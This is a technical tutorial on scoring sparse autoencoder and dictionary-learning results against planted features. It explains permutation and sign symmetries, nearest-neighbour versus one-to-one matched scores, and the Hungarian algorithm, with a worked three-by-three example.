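# One-to-one matching and permutation-invariant distances for learned dictionaries

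## Learned dictionaries and the symmetries a score must ignore

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that approximate each vector in a dataset as a weighted sum of a few unit-length vectors, called atoms. The methods learn the atoms from the data, and the full set of atoms is the dictionary. Researchers have long used dictionary learning in medical imaging, image restoration and genomics. More recently, they have applied it to the internal activations of language models, hoping that each atom corresponds to one concept the model uses.

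Dictionary learning returns atoms in no particular order. Comparing them with a known set of true directions, or with the atoms from a second training run, therefore requires a rule for matching them, and different rules can give the same dictionary very different scores.

### The model and the autoencoder

Write one data point as a vector $x$ with $m$ coordinates. Put the $d$ atoms side by side as the columns $a_1, \dots, a_d$ of a matrix $A$, and collect the weights in a vector $f$, the code. The model is

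$$x = A f = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \dots + f_d a_d ,$$

where most entries of $f$ are zero. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form of the restriction: at most $k$ entries of the code may differ from zero, and the sum need only approximate $x$. The experimenter sees $x$ alone. Both $A$ and $f$ are unknown.

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the space has dimensions. For example, the three atoms $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ are overcomplete in the plane. The point $(3,4)$ is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third, or any of infinitely many other combinations. Sparsity picks out the description with a single active atom. Overcompleteness matters for language models because of superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues,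 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by assigning them to an overcomplete set of directions. In a synthetic benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), 16,384 true directions share 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary by gradient descent. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the vector:

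$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each hidden unit is a latent, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, one atom of the learned dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, but the code must also be sparse. Older designs achieve this with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and a penalty on the sum of the activations. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

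Nobody has a list of the true directions inside a language model, so a direct test of recovery needs synthetic data made by sparsely mixing directions the experimenter chose, called planted features. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes an early test on SAEs. The researchers drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, combined a few at a time with non-negative weights, and found, to their slight surprise, that the decoder columns came close to the planted directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worked at a smaller scale, with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions and three features active in each of 50,000 data points.

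"Close" here means a high cosine similarity. The cosine of two unit-length vectors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are still about 26 degrees apart.

### Order and scale

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the planted dictionary perfectly. Its decoder matrix will still almost never equal $A$. Let $P$ be any permutation matrix, which shuffles columns, and $D$ any diagonal matrix with no zero on its diagonal, which stretches them. Then

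$$A f = A P D D^{-1} P^{\top} f = (A P D)(D^{-1} P^{\top} f),$$

since $D D^{-1}$ and $P P^{\top}$ are both the identity. The dictionary $APD$ with codes $D^{-1}P^{\top}f$ therefore produces exactly the same data as $A$ with codes $f$. The new codes have as many nonzero entries as the old ones, so a limit on the number of active atoms cannot separate the two descriptions either.

For example, let $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The code $(2,1)$ then represents the data point $2a_1 + a_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$. A learned dictionary that lists $a_2$ before $a_1$ represents the same point with the code $(1,2)$. If training also doubles the length of $a_2$ and halves that of $a_1$, the code for this point becomes $(0.5, 4)$.

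A naive comparison subtracts one dictionary matrix from the other column by column and takes the root of the summed squares. By this measure, the dictionary that has the correct atoms in swapped order is $\sqrt{0.8 + 0.8} \approx 1.26$ from the truth. A dictionary that keeps the order but gets the second atom wrong, with $(0.8, 0.6)$ in place of $(0.6, 0.8)$, is only 0.28 away, so it ranks far above the correct one. Averaging the cosines of corresponding columns has the same problem, giving 0.6 for the correct dictionary and 0.98 for the flawed one.

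Any invertible matrix $M$ would satisfy $Af = (AM)(M^{-1}f)$, so one might ask why the list stops at reorderings and rescalings. The reason is sparsity. A matrix that genuinely mixes atoms turns some code with one active entry into a code with several, and only the products $PD$ leave the number of active entries unchanged for every code. (Whether some quite different dictionary, not of the form $AM$ at all, could fit the same data equally well is another matter, and uniqueness theorems rule it out under conditions on the dictionary and the data.)

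The same algebra appears in independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, list two things ICA cannot determine, the order of the sources and their scale. They fix the scale by convention, giving every source unit variance.

Researchers who train SAEs usually fix the length of the atoms, because an activation penalty would otherwise reward ever longer ones. Doubling an atom while halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to the penalty. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, rescales every decoder column to unit length after each training step. In Song and colleagues' standard penalised autoencoder, the penalty multiplies each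 activation by the length of its atom, so moving scale between the two does not change it. Either way, the length of a learned atom carries no information about the feature, and a score based on cosines divides it out.

### Sign

The diagonal matrix $D$ may have negative entries. If atoms have unit length, the only possible scalings are $+1$ and $-1$, so the remaining symmetry is a signed permutation, which reorders the atoms and may flip the direction of each. Whether a score should also ignore these flips depends on which values the codes are allowed to take.

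A score for ICA should ignore sign, because multiplying both a source and its column of the mixing matrix by −1 leaves the model unchanged. Hyvärinen and Oja call this ambiguity insignificant in most applications. In their speech example, they count the separation as a success even though the recovered signals have reversed signs.

An ordinary SAE is different, because its activations cannot be negative. Flipping a latent reverses the sign of its encoder weights, its bias and its decoder column $a$. If the latent's input was 2 before the flip, the ReLU returned 2 and the decoder added $2a$ to the reconstruction. After the flip, the input is −2, the ReLU returns 0, and the latent adds nothing. Multiplying the encoder weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing the decoder column by $c$ would leave the reconstruction unchanged, since the ReLU of $cu$ is $c$ times the ReLU of $u$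 for positive $c$, but this fails for $c = -1$. A latent with decoder column $-a$ can only add nonnegative multiples of $-a$, so it stands for a different feature.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, find the same restriction to nonnegative activations in three common activation functions: ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU (which zeroes everything under a threshold). Under this restriction, a concept with two poles, such as male and female, needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ activations of largest magnitude with their signs. One latent can then represent both poles, and flipping the signs of an atom and its activations together again leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

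Much of the literature still scores with absolute cosines, which treat $-a$ and $a$ as equally good. Song and colleagues' matched score is the mean absolute cosine over the best pairing that uses no direction twice, and they state that exactly opposite directions count as perfectly correlated. This is reasonable for their planted data, because the weights are Gaussian and negative as often as positive, so nothing in the data distinguishes a planted direction from its reverse. It is less clearly reasonable for the autoencoder, because their theoretical argument assumes an encoder that keeps signs, while they describe TopK as typically operating after a ReLU.

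Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopt the absolute cosine, but their planted features have non-negative weights. Each true direction therefore has a definite sign, and the absolute value treats a direction and its negative as the same when they are not equivalent in the data. Patil and colleagues instead match decoder columns between training runs by signed cosine, which suits their non-negative codes.

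Taking the absolute value of the cosine can give full credit to a latent that points in the opposite direction from the planted feature. Training won't necessarily remove such a latent, because the decoder bias can make it useful. Suppose a planted feature $a$ is present with strength 1 in most data points and absent in the rest. An autoencoder can set its bias to $a$ and use a latent along $-a$ that fires when the feature is missing. The reconstruction is then perfect and the absolute cosine is 1, but the latent is active on exactly the inputs where the feature is absent. Something similar occurs in training. On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that every conventional SAE they trained had an atom closely resembling the negative of its bias, and in the ReLU and JumpReLU versions this was the most frequently active atom.

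Absolute cosines also do not distinguish an opposed pair from a duplicate. Suppose one dictionary contains $a$ and $-a$, and another contains $a$ twice. With non-negative codes, the first can represent both poles of a concept, but the second can represent only one. Their matched score is 1 with absolute cosines. With signed cosines it is 0, because $-a$ must be matched with a copy of $a$.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define two trained autoencoders as equivalent if a signed permutation approximately maps one onto the other. This is the right symmetry for AbsTopK, which they adopt, but it allows sign flips that are not symmetries of their baseline, the plain TopK autoencoder. Even with sign ignored, two TopK runs reached a mean absolute cosine of only 0.606 after matching, against 0.935 for two AbsTopK runs, on synthetic data with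 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and planted weights of both signs. A likely reason is that TopK needs a separate latent for each sign of each direction, or 8,192 in total, and the dictionary has only 4,096. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M the gap was much smaller, 0.813 against 0.873, so the synthetic figures probably overstate how much the sign restriction lowers agreement between runs in practice.

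A sensible default is therefore to use signed cosines for autoencoders with non-negative activations and absolute cosines where codes can take either sign. Reporting both would take little extra work, and any gap between them would show how many matches are flipped.

### The maximum-similarity score

The simplest way to make a score indifferent to order is to let every direction look for its own nearest neighbour. Let $A$ hold $n$ true directions $a_i$ and $B$ hold $p$ learned ones $b_j$. The maximum-similarity score has two versions:

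$$S_{\text{true}\to\text{learned}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad S_{\text{learned}\to\text{true}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \max_{i}\, \cos(a_i, b_j).$$

The true-to-learned version measures how well each planted feature is matched by its closest counterpart in the dictionary, so surplus latents do not affect it. The learned-to-true version measures how close each latent is to its nearest planted feature, and does not penalize planted features that are missing from the dictionary.

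Conjecture used the true-to-learned version, under the name mean max cosine similarity, because a perfect dictionary may still be a permutation of the true one. Language-model activations have no true dictionary, so the team put the smaller of two learned dictionaries in its place and searched the larger one for nearest neighbours. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) still uses the underlying quantity, reporting the best cosine for each of 256 planted features and counting how many reach 0.90. The autoencoder did not recover all 256 in any of the paper's training runs.

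Both versions ignore the order of the directions, and neither requires dictionaries of equal size. But both let one direction be the nearest neighbour of many. If every latent were a copy of the same planted feature, the learned-to-true score would be a perfect 1. One-to-one matching prevents this by matching each direction at most once.

On real activations, requiring one-to-one matches can seem to make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M from different random starting points, computing both the average similarity under one-to-one matching and the average of each latent's maximum similarity. The two averages moved together as the number of latents, the number active at once and the length of training changed, with the maximum-similarity average only slightly higher.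 The latents that scored higher without the restriction all had a closest neighbour that was already matched to another latent. It remains to be asked whether the gap between the two scores ever grows large enough to reverse a conclusion, and whether the restriction introduces errors of its own.

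## One-to-one matching and the Hungarian algorithm

Two dictionaries can be paired one-to-one in many ways, so a matched score also needs a rule for choosing a pairing. The usual rule is to choose the one with the largest total similarity. Finding this pairing is an example of the linear assignment problem, a standard problem in operations research. Kuhn (1955), in *The Hungarian method for the assignment problem*, described it as assigning each of $n$ people to a different one of $n$ jobs so that the sum of the $n$ scores is as large as possible, given a score for each person at each job. For dictionaries, the people are the true directions, the jobs are the learned directions, and the score is the cosine similarity between two directions.

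### The matched score

Let $C$ be the matrix with one row for each true direction $a_i$, one column for each learned direction $b_j$, and entries $c_{ij} = |\cos(a_i, b_j)|$. A one-to-one matching $M$ is a choice of $n$ entries, no two in the same row or column, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary. The matched score is

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} c_{ij} .$$

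MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient, a name from independent component analysis. (The Matthews correlation coefficient used in classifier research is also abbreviated MCC but is unrelated.) Song and colleagues call it GT-MCC when one of the dictionaries is the planted "ground truth", and PW-MCC, for pairwise, when both come from independent training runs. The formula can use signed cosines instead of absolute ones without changing the algorithm that finds the maximum.

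Maximising the sum of the cosines can result in a slightly worse pair in one place in exchange for a larger gain elsewhere. An alternative is to maximise the smallest cosine in the pairing. This is called bottleneck matching, and it is closer to the worst-atom distances of dictionary-learning theory.

Three true and three learned directions have only 3! = 6 complete pairings. For the 16 planted features in Song and colleagues' small experiment, there are about 21 trillion, so checking every pairing is infeasible for any dictionary of practical size.

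### A worked example

Suppose the absolute cosines between three true features (rows) and three latents (columns) are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.97 & 0.10 \\ 0.60 & 0.55 & 0.20 \\ 0.10 & 0.15 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A greedy procedure picks the largest entry, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. It first picks 0.98, which pairs feature 1 with latent 1. The largest remaining entry is 0.95, which pairs feature 3 with latent 3. That leaves feature 2 with latent 2, at 0.55. The mean is $(0.98 + 0.95 + 0.55)/3 \approx 0.827$.

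Swapping the first two latents raises the mean score. Feature 1 with latent 2 scores 0.97, feature 2 with latent 1 scores 0.60, and feature 3 with latent 3 still scores 0.95, for a total of 2.52. The swap lowers feature 1's score by only 0.01 and raises feature 2's by 0.05. The other four pairings all separate feature 3 from latent 3, and none has a total above 1.33. The matched score is therefore $(0.97 + 0.60 + 0.95)/3 = 0.840$.

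The optimal matching pairs feature 1 with its second-best latent and feature 2 with latent 1, even though latent 1 has a cosine of 0.98 with feature 1. This happens because the first two latents both point almost exactly at feature 1, while feature 2 has no good counterpart but the matching must still assign it a latent. Anyone who used these pairs to label the latents would label latent 1 wrongly. A pair in the best matching is therefore not always a pair of nearest neighbours, and a pair with a low cosine usually should not be interpreted.

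### How the Hungarian algorithm works

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without listing the alternatives. It attaches a number $u_i$ to each row and a number $v_j$ to each column, called potentials, and keeps them large enough that

$$u_i + v_j \ge c_{ij} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

The difference $u_i + v_j - c_{ij}$ is the slack of the pair, and it is never negative. Now take a square matrix and any complete pairing. Each row and each column appears in it exactly once, so adding the inequality over its pairs gives

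$$\sum_{(i,j)\in M} c_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_i u_i + \sum_j v_j .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the pairing, so any valid potentials give an upper bound on the total of every pairing. If a pairing uses only pairs with zero slack, its total equals this bound, and no other pairing can have a higher total. The algorithm works towards such a pairing by building a partial one from zero-slack pairs, and it adjusts the potentials when those pairs do not allow a larger one.

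For the example, start with each row's potential equal to its largest entry and every column's potential equal to zero: $u = (0.98, 0.60, 0.95)$ and $v = (0, 0, 0)$. The ceiling is 2.53. The slacks are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.01 & 0.88 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0.40 \\ 0.85 & 0.80 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The algorithm can pair a feature with a latent only where their entry is zero. It pairs feature 1 with latent 1 and feature 3 with latent 3. Feature 2's only zero is at latent 1, which is already matched.

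The algorithm next looks for an augmenting path, which runs from an unmatched row to an unmatched column and alternates between zero-slack pairs outside the matching and pairs inside it. Adding the outside pairs to the matching and removing the inside ones makes the matching one pair larger and leaves every row and column on the path with exactly one partner. The search starts at feature 2, reaches latent 1, and then reaches latent 1's partner, feature 1. Feature 1 has no other zero-slack pair, so the search stops after reaching two rows, features 1 and 2, and one column, latent 1.

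At this point the potentials change. Among pairs of a reached row and an unreached column, the smallest slack is 0.01, for feature 1 and latent 2. The algorithm subtracts 0.01 from the potentials of the two reached rows and adds 0.01 to that of the reached column, giving $u = (0.97, 0.59, 0.95)$ and $v = (0.01, 0, 0)$. The slacks become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.87 \\ 0 & 0.04 & 0.39 \\ 0.86 & 0.80 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

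Feature 1 now has a second zero, at latent 2, which is unmatched. The augmenting path runs from feature 2 to latent 1, back to feature 1, and on to latent 2. Exchanging the pairs along it matches feature 2 with latent 1 and feature 1 with latent 2. All three features are now matched, their cosines add up to 2.52, and the potentials add up to $0.97 + 0.59 + 0.95 + 0.01 = 2.52$. A reader can confirm that the matching is optimal by checking nine inequalities and one sum, without repeating the search.

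The update is safe in general. Reached rows and reached columns change by opposite amounts, $\delta$ and $-\delta$ in some order, so the slack between them stays the same. The slack between an unreached row and a reached column rises. The slack between a reached row and an unreached column falls by $\delta$, which is the smallest slack of that kind, so none goes below zero and at least one new zero appears. The row and column of an existing match are either both reached or both unreached, so matched pairs keep their zero slack. There is always one more reached row than reached columns, so each update lowers the ceiling by $\delta$. Each update brings at least one new column within reach, so the search finds a free column after at most $n$ updates.

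The starting ceiling of 2.53 is three times the true-to-learned maximum-similarity score. The algorithm starts from the nearest-neighbour answer and lowers it only as much as needed to make the matching one-to-one. In this example, removing the collision lowers the sum by 0.01 and the mean by about 0.003.

### History

Kuhn named the method after two Hungarian mathematicians, Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. He later wrote that it began in the autumn of 1953, when a translation of a paper by Egerváry, combined with a result of Kőnig's, provided the basis for a good algorithm. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* begins with a simpler problem, in which each person either qualifies for a job or does not, and then uses a step derived from Egerváry to reduce the general problem to that one. The version above has the same two parts. The potentials determine which pairs have zero slack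 and therefore count as "qualified", and an augmenting-path search solves the yes-or-no problem on those pairs.

In 1957 James Munkres showed that the number of steps in the Hungarian algorithm grows only as a power of $n$, which is why many papers and software packages call it the Munkres or Kuhn–Munkres algorithm. Carl Gustav Jacobi, who died in 1851, had already found essentially the same method. It appeared in a paper published in Latin in 1890, and Kuhn credits François Ollivier with discovering it there in 2005.

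### Cost and memory

The original algorithm needs on the order of $n^4$ steps. Later researchers reduced this to $n^3$ by storing the smallest slack found so far for each unreached column, which avoids scanning the whole matrix at each update. Goldberg and Kennedy (1995) give the bound for the Hungarian method as $O(n(m + n \log n))$, where $m$ is the number of pairs the matching may use. A full cosine matrix allows all $n^2$ pairs, which makes the bound cubic.

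For two dictionaries of 32,000 directions each, the matrix has 1.024 billion entries and takes about 4.1 gigabytes at four bytes per number, or 8.2 gigabytes at eight. A solver that converts its input to eight-byte numbers, such as the one in the Python library SciPy, may need both copies in memory at once. If the solver took $32{,}000^3$ steps, or about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$, it would run for about nine hours at a billion steps per second. Real runs are usually much shorter, because most rows reach a free column after a brief search. Computing the cosines is easier. In 768 dimensions it takes about $8 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, which graphics processors handle quickly.

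Keeping only the 50 largest cosines in each row saves memory. It leaves 1.6 million pairs out of 1.024 billion and makes Goldberg and Kennedy's bound roughly 500 times smaller. The shortened list may not contain a complete matching, in which case some rows need more candidates. Even a complete matching on the list might not be the best one overall. To test this, one can recompute the discarded cosines one block at a time and check that the potentials satisfy $u_i + v_j \ge c_{ij}$ for them too. If they do, the matching is optimal for the full matrix, which never has to be held in memory all at once.

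### Other solvers

When Bertsekas (1981) reviewed the field, the most popular solvers were Hungarian codes and specialised forms of the simplex method, a general procedure for linear optimisation, and published comparisons gave conflicting results on which was faster. Much current software uses the algorithm that Jonker and Volgenant published in 1987. Like the Hungarian algorithm, it uses potentials and augmenting paths, but it chooses shortest paths and matches most rows in quick initial passes before the main search. Its worst-case running time is still cubic. SciPy uses a variant of it, so results attributed to "the Hungarian algorithm" may have come from this one. The score is the same because every exact solver finds the same maximum, but the pairing can differ if several are tied for best, for instance when the dictionary contains two identical latents.

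Auction algorithms instead give each latent a price, initially zero. At each step, they pair an unmatched feature with the latent that has the highest cosine minus price, and unmatch any feature previously paired with that latent. They then raise the latent's price by its margin over the feature's second-best option, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, feature 1 is first matched to latent 1, whose price rises to 0.011. Latent 1 is still the best option for feature 2, at 0.589 against 0.55, so it is reassigned to feature 2 and its price rises to 0.051. Latent 2 is now the better option for feature 1, and pairing them gives the optimal matching. In general, the mean cosine of the final matching is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

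Greedy pairing offers no such control. With non-negative scores, it is guaranteed to reach only half the optimal total. The possible loss is smaller when the scores are cosines and the matches are close, because angles obey a triangle inequality. Suppose greedy pairing joins $a_1$ to $b_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$. The angle between $a_2$ and $b_2$ is at most the sum of the angles from $a_2$ to $b_1$, from $b_1$ to $a_1$ and from $a_1$ to $b_2$. If the cosines of those three angles are all at least 0.97, each angle is at most about 14 degrees, so the leftover pair is at most about 42 degrees apart and has a cosine of at least about 0.74. The loss can be larger when cosines are moderate, which is also when the choice of partner is least clear.

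Greedy pairing can understate the matched score but never overstate it. The size of the error varies between dictionaries, so a difference between two greedy scores may partly reflect how close each pairing came to the optimum. There is little reason to use greedy pairing when an exact solution is feasible. If the dictionaries differ in size, adding rows or columns of zeros makes the matrix square without changing the best total.

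### From matched signals to matched directions

The score was developed for nonlinear independent component analysis, in which an unknown nonlinear function mixes the hidden sources. There is no mixing matrix whose columns could serve as the true dictionary directions, so an experimenter can instead compare the signals, meaning the true value of each source at each data point and the value the method estimates.

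Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, did this with 20 artificial sources whose variance changed over time. They mixed the sources with a neural network, trained a second network to recognise which time segment each data point came from, and applied linear ICA to its outputs. In theory, this recovers a fixed function of each source, similar to its absolute value, so they correlated that function of the true source with its estimate and averaged the coefficients.

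In modern notation, with $z_i$ the true signals, $\hat z_j$ the estimates and $\pi$ a permutation, the score is

$$\mathrm{MCC}_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\operatorname{corr}\!\left(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right| ,$$

where the correlation runs over data points. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) took its implementation from code that Morioka had released in 2018, and describes the matching step as an assignment problem for the Munkres algorithm. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) gives the same definition and suggests the auction algorithm as a solver.

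*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) calls the score a standard measure in ICA, and describes the matching as assigning each latent component to the source that correlates with it best. That wording is a little loose because it fits a nearest-neighbour rule, whereas the three-by-three example shows that the best one-to-one assignment can pair a component with a different source. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 conference and journal papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and the related field of causal representation learning. They found the score in 25 papers and the next most common measure in nine.

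The choice of correlation determines which errors the score ignores. Pearson correlation ignores the scale and offset of each signal. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, also ignores any distortion that preserves order, such as cubing. The 2020 study of temporal sparse coding used Spearman correlation to avoid penalising a latent for tracking a factor nonlinearly.

A sparse autoencoder learns dictionary vectors (its decoder directions) as well as codes, so the score can be computed for either. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) computed it for both, matching learned codes to true codes to evaluate the encoder and learned dictionary vectors to true ones to evaluate the dictionary. They used the Hungarian algorithm when the learned and true sets were the same size and a greedy approximation when they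 weren't. Song and colleagues compared only the dictionary vectors.

O'Neill and colleagues define the entries as Pearson correlations in both uses. The Pearson correlation of two vectors is their cosine after subtracting from each the mean of its own coordinates. In two dimensions, this subtraction makes the comparison useless. For example, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ become $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$, whose correlation is −1, so in absolute value two directions 53 degrees apart count as a perfect match. In the eight dimensions of O'Neill and colleagues' main synthetic experiments, the subtraction removes one dimension out of eight. In 768 dimensions it rarely matters, unless the vectors share a large offset. The cosine is still the right measure for directions, because rotating the coordinate axes changes the Pearson correlation but not the cosine.

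### Why the two versions disagree

The direction-based score depends only on the two dictionaries, while the activation-based score also depends on the encoder and the data. A small example shows how much the two scores can differ.

Let the planted directions be $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the decoder have learned both exactly, so the direction-based score is 1. Suppose the encoder simply takes the dot product of the input with each direction and applies a ReLU. For a data point $f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2$ with non-negative weights, the first latent's activation is $f_1 + 0.6 f_2$ and the second's is $0.6 f_1 + f_2$, because the two directions overlap. If the weights have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, each latent's correlation with its own feature is

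$$\frac{1 + 0.6\rho}{\sqrt{1.36 + 1.2\rho}} .$$

This is 0.857 when the features are uncorrelated, 0.929 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.986 when $\rho = 0.9$. Only how often the features occur together differs between these cases, since the autoencoder is the same. Joshi and colleagues derive the general result that as the correlation between true factors approaches 1, the Pearson version of the score approaches 1 even for an encoder that mixes the factors.

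A dictionary can be perfect and still have inaccurate activations. O'Neill and colleagues tested the encoder separately by fixing the decoder at the true dictionary, which makes a direction-based score perfect by construction, and training only the encoders. An encoder with a hidden layer reached an activation-based score nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's, and optimising the code separately for each input did better again. They also proved that the standard encoder cannot recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

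The reverse failure can also occur. Suppose two features, with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, always occur together at equal strength. Two identical latents pointing along $(0.707, 0.707)$ can reconstruct every data point exactly, and their activations correlate perfectly with both features. The activation-based score is 1, even though the autoencoder has found neither direction. The direction-based score is 0.707, which correctly reflects this mismatch.

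Whether to compare decoder directions or latent activations depends on how the latents will be used. Changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations relies on the decoder, while detecting a concept in text relies on the latent's own activations. Directions can be compared only if both dictionaries are in the same space, so autoencoders trained on different models or layers need a further mapping. Latent activations can be compared across models and layers without one if both autoencoders receive the same inputs, but this requires enough data for the correlations to be reliable.

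Both versions remain in use, and both are often called MCC. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) correlates signals even though its mixing is linear and a matrix of true directions exists. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits the score to Hyvärinen and Morioka and also applies it to the latent variables themselves. Its MCC values are therefore not comparable with Song and colleagues', although both papers study sparse autoencoders and solve an assignment problem.

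## When matched scores and maximum-similarity scores disagree

A similarity matrix yields two maximum-similarity scores and a matched score, whether its entries compare directions or activations. The true-to-learned maximum score, $R$, uses the largest entry in each row, and the learned-to-true maximum score, $C$, uses the largest in each column. The matched score is $M$. In the three-by-three example that introduced the Hungarian algorithm, $R = 0.843$, $C = 0.967$ and $M = 0.840$. Only $C$ does not reflect the lack of a good latent for feature 2, because every latent in that example is close to some feature.

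### The order of the three scores

Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between true feature $i$ and latent $j$, with $n$ features and $p$ latents. Suppose first that there are at least as many latents as features. A one-to-one matching then gives each feature $i$ a latent of its own, $\pi(i)$. That latent cannot be more similar to the feature than the feature's nearest latent is, so for the best matching

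$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{i\pi(i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j s_{ij} = R .$$

If there are no more latents than features, every latent has a partner, and the same argument applied to the columns gives $M \le C$. Dictionaries of equal size satisfy both inequalities.

$M$ equals $R$ exactly when one can choose a nearest latent for every feature without choosing any latent twice. If several latents are equally near a feature, any of them may be chosen. Such a choice is a one-to-one matching with mean $R$, and no matching has a higher mean. Conversely, if $M = R$, every term in the left-hand sum must equal the corresponding term on the right, since none exceeds it. The best matching then pairs each feature with a nearest latent and uses no latent twice. The condition for $M = C$ is the same with features and latents exchanged.

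The restriction on size matters because $M$ averages over the smaller dictionary and can therefore leave out missing features. For example, a dictionary whose only latent equals one of two perpendicular features has $R = 0.5$ but $M = 1$. Either $R$ or $C$ can be larger, and they average over different sets. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares two autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, and its nearest-neighbour search produces 1,536 numbers in one direction and 768 in the other.

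With these inequalities, we can use a published score to answer questions about one that nobody computed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if its nearest latent had a cosine above 0.8. When the features varied widely in frequency, three of the four architectures recovered only 7–9% of them, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. One-to-one matching could not raise these figures, since any feature matched to a latent with a cosine above 0.8 also has a nearest latent above 0.8. The paper's negative conclusion would therefore also hold under one-to-one matching.

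A high matched score implies a high true-to-learned maximum score. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 160 latents on 80 planted features and obtained a matched score of 0.95. The true-to-learned maximum score, computed from the same absolute cosines, must have been at least 0.95.

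### The separation condition

Two features can share a nearest latent only if that latent lies reasonably close to both, and this is impossible when the features are far apart and the latents accurate. To make this exact, let $\theta$ be the smallest angle between any two true features, and suppose that every true feature has a latent less than $\theta/2$ away. If one latent $b$ were nearest to two features $a_i$ and $a_k$, the triangle inequality for angles would give

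$$\angle(a_i, a_k) \;\le\; \angle(a_i, b) + \angle(b, a_k) \;<\; \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{\theta}{2} = \theta ,$$

which contradicts the choice of $\theta$. The nearest latents are therefore all different, and $M = R$.

If the dictionaries are also equal in size, the matching includes every latent. Each latent is less than $\theta/2$ from its partner and so more than $\theta/2$ from every other feature. Its partner is therefore its nearest feature, so $C$ also equals $M$. With absolute cosines the proof is the same, except that the angles are between undirected lines and never exceed 90 degrees.

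If $\mu$ is the largest cosine between two true features, being within half the smallest angle means having a cosine above

$$\cos\frac{\theta}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\mu}{2}} .$$

If no two features have a cosine above 0.3, matching and nearest neighbours give the same score once every feature has a latent with cosine above $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.81$. The threshold is 0.71 for perpendicular features and 0.87 for features at cosine 0.5. It cannot be lower. For example, a latent exactly halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.707 with each and can be the nearest latent to both.

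The proof also works for each feature separately, using half the angle between that feature and its nearest neighbour. In the synthetic benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the largest absolute cosine between a planted feature and any other averages about 0.15, so a typical feature needs a latent with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to it. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents, the width they recommend, cannot provide such a latent for each of the 16,384 features, however well it is trained.

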